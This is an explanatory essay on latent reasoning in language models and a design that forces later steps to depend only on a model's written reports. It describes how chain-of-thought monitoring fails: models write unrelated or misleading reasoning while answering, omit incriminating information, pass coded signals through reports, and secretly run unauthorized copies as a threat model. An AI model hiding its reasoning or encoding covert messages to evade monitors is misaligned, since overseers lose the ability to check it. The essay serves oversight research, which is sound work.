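# Making a model's reports of its hidden reasoning the only input to its later steps

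## Silent reasoning, written reasoning and self-reports

Silent reasoning, or latent reasoning, is computation that a language model carries out in its internal activations without writing it as text. In written reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps that a person can read before it answers. Current systems do both at once. If someone asks the model about its silent reasoning, it will reply with a report, which is text stating the content or result of its own earlier reasoning. Because of how language models pass information from one step to the next, nothing in their ordinary design ensures that this report matches the reasoning that took place.

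### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model converts each token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and the vectors it produces are called hidden activations, or hidden states. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with that token as its input.

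To avoid recomputing every earlier position for each new token, the software stores part of what each layer computed in the key-value cache, or simply the cache. Later tokens can therefore use earlier silent work, but only in part. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, the computation at position t and layer ℓ can draw only on states from earlier positions and from layers below ℓ. If a useful intermediate result first appears at layer 30 while the model processes some token, layers 31 and up can use it at later tokens, but layer 1 never can, so the result cannot go through the whole stack again. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache, and only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

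A token from a vocabulary of V tokens conveys at most log₂ V bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each, a ratio of roughly 2,700. The hidden-state figure is a storage size, and a model presumably uses far less of it, so the ratio is an upper limit on the gap.

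### Notes before the answer, explanations after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to notes in a scratchpad. The model does one step, writes down the result, and feeds the note back in to start the next step. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical books on language models, gives an example in a September 2026 article. A model asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 first writes 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The second attempt builds on the failed one, which is now part of the input.

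Writing out its reasoning lets a model carry out more dependent steps. A stack of L layers allows about L such steps in one forward pass, which is too few for some problems. If the model writes T tokens along the way, each one starts the computation again at the bottom layer, and the longest possible chain grows to about T times L steps. The text serves as working memory, and safety researchers care about it because the model needs it for hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued for reading these chains to catch an intent to misbehave, while conceding that this method lets some misbehavior through.

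Now suppose the model answers "3 and 7" and the user then asks how it found them. The model runs more forward passes over the conversation and writes an explanation. The explanation may well be accurate, since the cache still holds traces of the earlier work. But if someone deleted it or replaced it with a false one, the answer would stay the same. Apart from whatever the user asks next, nothing depends on the explanation, so a wrong step in it doesn't hurt the model's performance on the task the way a wrong step in a chain of thought can.

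However, a chain of thought is not necessarily a full record of a model's reasoning. Silent work can also reach the answer through the cache, and the model may not need notes for an easy question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, describes how testers asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else in its written reasoning. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and still answered correctly, though nothing in the text visibly contributed to the answer. The failure was subtler in tests on health questions and destructive actions, where the testers' interventions shifted the model's answers but the written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of those interventions.

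### How designers extend silent reasoning

A token carries little information from the top of the stack back to the bottom, so one obvious alternative is to send back something that carries more. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, does this directly. During its reasoning phase, the model skips the step that turns the top hidden state into a token and uses that vector itself as the next input. It can repeat this several times before it returns to ordinary text, and those steps produce nothing to read.

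Looping, also known as recurrent depth, adds computation without adding tokens. The model sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it chooses a token. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. Its hidden states go through all 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of stored weights. Each pass keeps its own cache. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and in 2025 Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat a block of layers any number of times when it answers. They trained it with a random number of loops, which lets the user choose 8, 32 or 64 loops afterwards. Raschka reports that scores on a commonsense benchmark level off after about eight loops, while scores on grade-school mathematics and programming keep improving.

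Loops also appear to make training more efficient. A September 2026 paper that Raschka discusses compared looped and conventional models at about equal computation per token, and estimated that the looped ones need 6.8 to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. This gives designers a reason to use loops even if they have no wish to hide a model's reasoning.

The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 still picks and prints a token at every step, but its next input combines that token with the previous top-layer state. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token acts as a gate that sets how much of each component gets through. Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models of this kind on up to 400 billion tokens. These matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, with under 1% extra computation per token. In a November follow-up,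 *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read the deeper layers' outputs from the previous token. This beat the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes they tried, which went up to 4 billion parameters. They also found that feeding back a layer somewhat below the top works better than feeding back the top layer, perhaps because the top state is specialized for predicting a token that the next step receives anyway.

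The designs differ in how much reasoning can bypass the text. In a looped model with separate caches, the silent work per token is longer but still bounded, and a result must become a token before it can go through the whole stack again. A full-bandwidth model doesn't have this restriction, because an unbroken chain of hidden states runs from token to token beneath output that looks like ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues stress that the total depth of decoding stays the same, at about T times L. However, more of that depth can bypass the words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much. It is less clear whether the written reasoning also gets shorter. It did in Wang and colleagues' base model on a set of mathematics problems, but Raschka notes that the effect disappeared once the model had learned to follow instructions.

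### GPT-6 Astra

Several companies say they loop layers. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times per token, according to Xiong and colleagues. Outsiders have to guess whether the largest commercial models do the same, and they did so publicly in September 2026.

On September 1 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI was using recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim notes that the claim came from one anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Two days later, Kahn (2026) repeated the claim in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* and added that the loops covered only part of the architecture. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already responded on social media that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including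 Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

That sentence leaves open whether the model uses looping. Raschka points out that it would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers equally well, but still considers looping highly likely. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted on September 5 that OpenAI had not confirmed reports of deliberately reduced visibility.

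Some accounts go further than this evidence supports. Kahn wrote that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops, but Kahn quotes nothing from Pachocki to that effect. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats limited looping as something OpenAI has acknowledged. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that the day a leading lab trains a recurrent model at that scale would be among the darkest of the AI era, and that "this day is not today". Korbak may have meant a model with unbounded recurrence, which would leave room for a few loops, but the statement is hardly an admission that OpenAI uses them.

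Pachocki's figure also gives no information about the next model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays a worry from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, that the developer of a looped model might start with few loops and be able to increase the number later with little or no retraining. Adding layers to a conventional model, by contrast, requires a new and more expensive training run. However, the largest looped models in the published literature typically use only two to four loops, and more might not be worthwhile at that scale.

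OpenAI disclosed much more about the model's behavior. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, states that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has better control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When testers told the models to follow an arbitrary rule in their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

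Astra can also do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured each model's horizon, which is the length of problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning. On competition mathematics, with length measured by the time a person would need, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested how well models track a variable through short programs, and found that Astra's horizon was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did better on both tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

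Astra still needs to write out long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to work secretly on mathematics problems during a programming job, using problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time.

OpenAI's position is that the architecture did not cause the drop in monitorability. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for other reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt that general capability explains the whole drop, because it was larger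 than earlier trends suggested. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the design. If Pachocki is right, avoiding loops will not be enough to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, because ordinary progress also reduces how much a model needs to write.

One proposed response is to make the model depend on its own written reports. The method lets a model reason silently for a limited segment, has it write a report, and then discards all the hidden activations from that segment, including the cache. The next segment can access the earlier silent work only through the report, so an omission or error in the report can affect what the model does next as well as what a human reader believes.

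## What makes a report constrain later reasoning

Suppose a model has to order a part from the cheapest of three suppliers. In its first segment it silently reads a table showing that supplier A charges 430, B charges 410 and C charges 455, and then it writes the report "B is cheapest". The software discards the table and all the hidden activations from that segment. In the second segment the model sees only the report and a standing instruction to buy, and it orders from B. The writer is the computation that produces a report, and the reader is the later computation that uses it; in this example they are the same model run twice.

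If someone changes one letter of the report, from B to C, before the second segment starts, the model orders from C and pays 45 more than it had to, because it has no other information about which to choose. But if the software also shows the price table again, the same edit may have no effect, because the model can compare the three prices itself and order from B. The two cases differ only in what the model can see besides the report.

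### Three conditions

A report is load-bearing if later computation depends on it, so that changing the report changes what follows. For the proposed design this amounts to three conditions:

1. The report is enough for the next step (sufficiency).
2. Nothing else carries the earlier work forward (exclusivity).
3. Changing the report changes the outcome (sensitivity).

Whether a report is sufficient depends on the next step. "B is cheapest" is enough to place an order, but if B is out of stock, the reader can't tell whether A or C is cheaper. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) makes this precise for software agents that must follow a long log of permissions as people grant and withdraw them. Such an agent doesn't need the log itself, only a state, meaning enough information to answer the questions it may face now and after further events.

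Models can be bad at writing such a state down. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, keep a ledger of current permissions and rewrite it every 16 events, using up to 256 tokens. After 256 events, its decisions were no better than chance. Only 8 of 80 ledgers mentioned the permission that the question was about, because the model had dropped entries it treated as inactive and never restored them. It still had space left, since the final ledgers took up only 171 tokens.

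*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives formal versions of sufficiency and sensitivity for written reasoning. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting a chain of reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probability of necessity is the chance that corrupting one step, then having the model rewrite the steps after it, would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Pruning the steps that failed the necessity test shortened chains for grade-school mathematics problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. Most of the original steps were therefore dispensable, but the procedure used the correct answers to select chains, so the accuracy gain is probably overstated.

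Both of these probabilities are defined in terms of the correct answer, but later steps can depend on a report whether or not it leads to the correct answer. The edited report "C is cheapest" is false, yet the purchase depends on it completely.

### Faithful, legible and plausible reports

A report is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced it, legible if a person can read and understand it, and plausible if a person would find it convincing. None of these properties makes it load-bearing. Suppose the writer picked B without comparing prices, only because the name was familiar from training, but reported "I compared the prices and B is cheapest". That report is legible, plausible and unfaithful, and the reader still relies on it. A faithful report, on the other hand, has no effect if the reader can see the table and ignores the report. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*,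 Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish load-bearing, which concerns the link from the text to the answer, from faithfulness, which concerns the link from the computation to the text.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) shows how text can drive reasoning without explaining it. It imagines a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. Everything they do next depends on the board, but the board omits any calculation done in their head, and the words may be a private shorthand.

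Their worked example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it by the rule Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀. It needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" does not explain 42 or reveal the rule. A second program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only every other one. A third could add 10 to each number when it writes and subtract 10 when it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which works just as well for the program but misleads anyone who takes it at face value.

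These examples show what is possible but are not evidence that language models do it. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human text may make a model more likely to use words in their ordinary sense.

### The argument for relying on reports

The case for the design has three premises:

1. Earlier silent work reaches later steps only through the report.
2. The reader cannot redo that work.
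3. The words mean to the reader what they mean to a person.
4. So a person who reads the report knows what was passed on.

The person learns only that the writer passed on "B is cheapest", not how the writer reached that view or whether it is true.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 matters because the person usually wants to know what the later steps rely on, which can include more than the writer passed on. For example, a reader that redoes the price comparison also learns that A is second cheapest, and can act on that fact even if no report mentions it. Premise 3 can also fail if the writer and reader share a code that a person would miss, but that problem is separate from the two premises about access.

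### Bypass

A bypass is any route other than the report by which earlier silent work reaches later steps. The key-value cache is the obvious one. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache of a standard transformer holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens. If the software deletes the cache but leaves the price table in the input, the next forward pass rebuilds the cache, so the table must also be removed. But when a model feeds its hidden vectors back as input, as Coconut does, its cache has entries for steps that never had a token. Deleting those entries removes information that the model cannot recompute from the remaining text.

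The report's own cache entries can also leak the hidden reasoning. As the writer produces the words "B is cheapest", each token attends to the silent segment, so the hidden states stored for those tokens may also contain the prices. If the software deletes the silent segment's cache but keeps the report's, the reader still receives vectors computed from the silent segment. To prevent this, the software has to pass the report to the reader as text and recompute its activations without the silent segment.

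Files are another route for any model that can use tools. The first segment might save a spreadsheet, or move B to the top of a supplier list that the second segment later opens. Redwood Research sorts such routes by whether they lengthen the chain of computation that never passes through text. Stored activations that the model later reads back lengthen it, as do hidden states that travel alongside ordinary tokens and weights that the system keeps updating during a task. Written summaries, text memories and text messages between agents don't. This is a sensible way to count hidden computation, but premise 1 is stricter because it also rules out readable routes outside the report, such as the spreadsheet, which someone who reads only the report will miss. The designer has to remove the file or treat it as part of the report and have someone read it.

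Shared weights are not a bypass as long as they stay fixed during the task, because weights trained months ago contain nothing about today's prices. They do make re-derivation more likely, since the same model tends to work out the same question in the same way. They can also give the reader a default. A model that training has left inclined to choose B whenever it lacks information will order from B even when the report is blank, which can look like successful communication.

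Leaving the original question in view could violate premise 2. It does not violate premise 1, because the question contains none of the writer's silent work either. A designer will usually want to keep at least part of the question, because the reader has to know its task.

### How much a report can carry

If there is no bypass, the length of the report limits how much can get through. Let H be the hidden work, R a report of L tokens from a vocabulary of V, and Y the later output. The mutual information I(H;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing one of H and Y reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

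I(H;Y) ≤ I(H;R) ≤ L log₂ V.

The left inequality holds because Y depends on H only through R, and processing R cannot add information about H. The right inequality holds because L tokens can form at most V^L different reports, and a choice among N possibilities conveys at most log₂ N bits.

With a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, and a 300-token report carries at most 4,983. For a memory of up to B tokens, where the length can also vary, Guo and Guo give a limit of (B + 1) log₂ V bits, or about 5,000 bits when B = 300. A single hidden vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each stores 65,536 bits, about 13 times as much. A report would have to be 3,946 tokens long to match it.

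The figure for the vector is a storage size, as in the per-token comparison by Zhu and colleagues. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of m vectors, m × d × log₂ B, where d is the number of coordinates the model effectively uses and B is here the number of values it can tell apart in each. For example, if a model used 400 coordinates and could distinguish 16 values in each, one vector would carry 1,600 bits, about as many as 97 tokens could. Liu and colleagues add that the usable amount also depends on how well the model encodes and reads the vectors. That amount is evidently not negligible, since their system replaced web search results with a few vectors and cut an agent's token use by 70 to 89%, while its answers improved.

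The limit applies to each handover. If each report replaces the last, a reader never gets more than L log₂ V bits. If the reports accumulate in the input, the tenth reader can use nine of them, so its limit is nine times as high.

None of this depends on what the report means. Choosing one supplier out of three takes less than 1.6 bits, and three prices below 1,000 fit into 30 bits, so even a short report has a lot of spare capacity. A writer could signal one extra bit by choosing between "B is cheapest" and "the cheapest is B" without violating the inequality. Redwood Research describes an extreme case in which a system translates its final activations into a long block of text, translates the text back into activations, and continues. If the block is long enough for a nearly perfect reconstruction, the system is effectively passing on hidden states, and Redwood does not count the text as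 a bottleneck. By the arithmetic above, about 4,000 tokens would be enough for one such vector even if the model used every bit of it. A 300-token limit would therefore make it much harder to copy hidden states in full, though it wouldn't stop a short coded message.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about monitors in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their monitor reads a model's chain of thought to predict some property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They prove that an ideal monitor can gain at most √(2I) in accuracy over one that sees only the prompt, where I is the information that the reasoning adds about that property. The reasoning must contain information about the output for the monitor to gain any accuracy, but this is not sufficient, because the information may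 not concern the property being predicted. For example, a report can determine which supplier gets the order without indicating whether the order will exceed the budget. A real monitor may also fail to extract relevant information that the reasoning does contain.

If the question X stays visible, the bound becomes conditional:

I(H;Y | X) ≤ I(H;R | X) ≤ L log₂ V.

When the reader also sees the question X, the report's length limits only what the reader learns about H beyond what X reveals. The total I(H;Y) can be larger, because the reader can reconstruct part of H from X. For example, if the reader can see the price table and knows the writer always picks the lowest price, the report adds zero bits.

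Under this measure, a report from a deterministic writer adds zero bits, however hard the problem is, because the question fixes H entirely. Suppose the question is a very large number and the report lists its prime factors. The reader might never find them unaided, but they don't count as new information because the number already determines them. Anwar and colleagues hold that the conditional information is positive whenever a task requires written reasoning, but that requires some randomness in what the model writes. Mutual information doesn't account for how much computation is needed to reach an answer, which is the entire subject of premise 2.

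### Re-derivation

Re-derivation means that the reader works out again what the writer found, instead of taking it from the report. Whether it can do so depends on how much computation the work needs and how much the reader has. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Ceiling of a Task*. One forward pass has a fixed depth, so they define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. They then let a model write its full chain of thought, replace the chain with something that does not depend on its content, such as filler tokens, and ask for the answer with the question still in view. However the model was trained, its accuracy can then be no higher than the ceiling. The resulting loss in accuracy, which they call the load-bearing gap, is therefore at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling.

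One task is to follow an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. For long series, no fixed-depth computation does better than guessing, which succeeds 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that had learned to write down the running result solved every series tested, up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the written results, their accuracy was between 1.5 and 1.9%. Results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear-cut. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, but they still solved 13 to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most.

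Comparing three prices is far below any such ceiling, so the reader doesn't need a report of the cheapest supplier while the table is visible. A report of harder work is harder to replace, but in the proposed design the reader has a whole silent segment to work with. If the writer and reader have equal budgets and the question is in view, the reader could redo the writer's entire segment, but would have no budget left for anything new. A reader in the tenth segment could not redo the previous nine. This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody has measured it on such a system. The theorem does cover models that take a constant number of hidden steps, but only for sufficiently long problems, and it does not specify that length for a given model.

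Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*Breaking the Chain*, 2026) tested something close to the supplier example with the table in view. They had twelve open models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a trace of a program's variables, from which a fixed rule gives the final answer. Then they edited the structure, left the original input in place, and checked whether the answer changed to match the edit. Models often gave answers that matched their own structure but not the edited one. On three of the four datasets, the share of answers that matched the structure fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points after the edit. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, it fell from 74% to 16% on program traces.

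Some of the failures were calculation errors rather than re-derivation. A model may accept the edited rubric and then add up the scores incorrectly. To separate the two, Somov and colleagues had some of the models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, and they attribute much of the original gap to faulty calculation. But inability does not easily explain the results on program traces, where the larger Qwen models had followed edits less well than some much smaller models. The larger models could apparently run the program themselves, so they didn't need the trace. The tool had to rely on the structure because it received nothing else, just as the second segment in the supplier example receives only the report.

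Telling a model to rely on the structure is a poor substitute for removing the input. When Somov and colleagues used a prompt that called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B improved from 52% to 63% on the grading task, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 27% to 17%. Fine-tuning on examples of following the edits worked better, though not on every task. The models were also more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct structure than one that repaired a wrong one, which makes it harder to steer a model by correcting its reports.

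Keeping the source in view can also hurt performance. When Guo and Guo showed models the raw permission log next to a correct summary of the current state, the models again made some of the mistakes they had made with the log alone.

### Changing the report and watching the result

A perturbation test alters a report and measures how much the later output changes. In the supplier example, the tester changes B to C. If the reader orders from C, the report has determined the purchase. An order from A would mean that the edit disturbed the reader but the reader didn't use its content. An order from B is the hardest result to interpret, because the reader may have had a bypass, redone the comparison, noticed the error, or defaulted to B. It therefore helps to fix the expected answer in advance and add controls. A blank report reveals any default. A rewording such as "B has the lowest price" should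 leave the order unchanged.

The test result also depends on how the text is changed. He and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. The models apparently needed only to find the sentence that stated the answer. A test that only reordered sentences would have wrongly suggested that the chain did not matter.

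Even if every edit to a report changes the reader's decision, the report may not be the reader's only input. A reader with access to both the report and the writer's cache could follow the report whenever the two disagree, but still use the cache to recover anything the report leaves out. The writer could then omit information without affecting the reader's decision. Perturbation tests can expose such a bypass, but evidence that there is none has to come from how the system is built.

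Jia and Mu used this kind of test to find out when a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the corrupted step, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed it in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. It did so in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic, where the numerical edits were of the same kind as in the grade-school problems.

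The figure for the harder tasks is uncertain. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Still, the overall pattern fits He and colleagues' theorem, since models depended on the text most where they would have struggled without it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had special training in reasoning, followed the errors in only 2.7 to 16.8% of cases across the three main datasets. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own work. Checking a report against the question is useful, but it makes a model depend less on the report. None of these models had learned to work from a report alone.

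If editing the text of a reasoning step changes a model's answer, the model might be reacting to the inconsistency the edit created in the transcript. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore compared text edits with activation patching, which copies hidden activations from one run into another. Their prompts listed facts about made-up words, in the form "the r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six such facts and state the word it reached at each step. For every step, they also wrote a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different word and the chain to a different, known answer. They recorded the activations at that word and inserted them where the original run stated its own word for the step. They counted a step as load-bearing only if the final answer changed to the predicted one.

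In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 of 36 had this effect in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when the same activations were inserted at random positions. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which gives a rough upper limit, worked in 83% of cases. Patches made after the model had given its answer never worked, as expected. Editing the text of the same steps worked in 88.2% of cases. Text edits outperformed patches by 20 points on two-link chains, which a model can easily follow again from the prompt, and by under 7 points on six-link chains.

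The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8%, and its rate fell from 68% at two links to 30% at six. This conflicts with Jia and Mu's finding that harder tasks make models depend more on the text. The two experiments differ in method and task, and the smaller model produced a usable run on only 120 of 250 items, so it is hard to say how reliable the reversal is.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far an answer depends on the stated steps, and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds. Another possible reason for the difference is that some of the patches failed because they were only partial edits. A patch at layer 8 leaves the cache for the layers below it unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to traces of the original word there.

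Patching results also vary widely with the method. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the hidden states at a model's reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning. They measured how much less likely this made the answer, compared with the same replacement at other positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same Qwen3-4B averaged 0.000 on a set of commonsense questions. Perhaps it could answer them without reasoning first. But Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score need not mean the model ignored its reasoning, because attention may already have copied the content to other positions.

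The case for text editing is much stronger in a true text bottleneck. The reader receives only words from the writer, so the original cannot survive an edit in lower layers or at other positions. If the reader still orders from B after the report is changed to "C is cheapest", a leftover activation cannot be the reason. The reader may have defaulted to B, redone the work from something still in view, or relied on a part of the report that the edit left unchanged, such as the word order.

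## How much a model can work out between two reports

A report can constrain only work that is too long to fit into one segment. Suppose the software requires a report after every 50 silent passes, which are forward passes that produce a hidden vector and no text. If choosing a supplier takes 40 passes, the model can compare the prices, pick B and place the order before it writes anything, so an error in its report can't affect the order. If the job takes 400 passes, it spans eight segments, and the model has to carry its intermediate results forward in seven reports. A mistake in any of them can spoil the order. The amount a model can work out between reports therefore determines how far apart they can be.

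### Counting dependent steps

How much a model can work out between two reports depends more on how many steps it can do in sequence than on its total number of operations, because a neural network does most of its operations in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if the hardware adds them in pairs and then adds the results in pairs. Extra hardware helps much less with some problems. For example, a computer can solve certain planning problems in reasonable time but, under widely believed conjectures, only through a long chain of dependent steps.

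In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind used this idea to measure hidden reasoning. They treat a model as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations (gates) joined by wires that never loop back. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. To cover a whole answer, they draw one copy of the network for each token and wire its output to the inputs of the later copies. Then they mark the points that a person can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through a marked point.

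The count of serial steps restarts at each token because every path that reaches a token ends there, and a new one begins. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out a chain of steps 1,000 passes long, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass. The computation continues through each token, but only as words, which a person could read if the model uses them in their ordinary sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that each point where the count restarts is only a snapshot of the model's state and may reveal little about the method that produced it.

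Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It also needs a limit on size, since a gigantic lookup table could replace almost any computation with a shallow one. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so all published depths are upper bounds. Using the shallowest circuit matters for designs like Mamba, which carries a hidden state from token to token. According to Redwood Research, a parallel calculation can produce the same results in far fewer dependent steps, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Coconut's silent passes can't be shortened this way.

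Redwood Research's September 2026 version of the measure keeps this structure, but lets a gate be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one and limits a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. It also sets conditions on how a model must have learned to use its tokens before they count as readable. The choice of gates has a large effect on the calculated depth, so depths are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth of 4,490, while Redwood gives 1,954.

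Redwood is interested in depth for safety reasons. Some of the things people fear most from AI, such as a model secretly running unauthorized copies of itself, seem to require making a plan and revising it repeatedly. A shallow model would have to do part of this in text, where a monitor might catch it. Redwood concedes that a model can do some harmful things with very little reasoning.

### The depth of one pass and of a thousand

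For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (the number of values in each hidden vector), S is the context length in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from sums, which make up most of the depth. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so a sum of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds.

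Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Redwood assumes that attention compares vectors of about 128 numbers and that each layer's transformation temporarily widens the vector by a factor of four. One layer then has a depth of 82:

| Step within a layer | Numbers summed | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the vectors that attention will compare | 4,096 | 12 |
| Compare two positions | 128 | 7 |
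| Combine information from all positions | 131,072 | 17 |
| Merge the results of attention | 4,096 | 12 |
| Transform the result, first half | 4,096 | 12 |
| Transform the result, second half | 16,384 | 14 |
| Other operations | | 8 |
| Total | | 82 |

With 60 layers, a full pass has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the width would add only 240 and doubling the context only 60.

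If the same model reasons silently, as Coconut does, a thousand passes in a row form one opaque path of 1,000 × 4,920 = 4,920,000 steps. If it writes a report every 50 passes, and each segment receives nothing from earlier segments except their reports, the longest opaque path is 50 × 4,920 = 246,000 steps, plus one more pass to produce the report's words. This is about a twentieth of the original length, although the model can still do as many steps in total.

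The limit on depth depends on clearing the hidden state at each report. If a model writes a report every 50 passes, a run of 1,000 passes has 19 boundaries between segments. If hidden state crosses one of them, two segments merge into a path of 492,000 steps. If it crosses all of them, for example because the software never clears the cache, the depth is 4,920,000 again, however many reports the model writes. Memory that stores activations between conversations is worse still, because each conversation can add to what the previous one left behind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore find no limit on the depth in terms of the model's size and the length of its text.

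Even 246,000 is very deep compared with current models. Redwood found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The model in the example would exceed 17,000 on its fourth silent pass. Redwood estimates from the trend among open models and the growth of training compute that the depth of conventional models grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, they would take nearly 20 years to achieve the 50-fold increase that comes from 50 silent passes.

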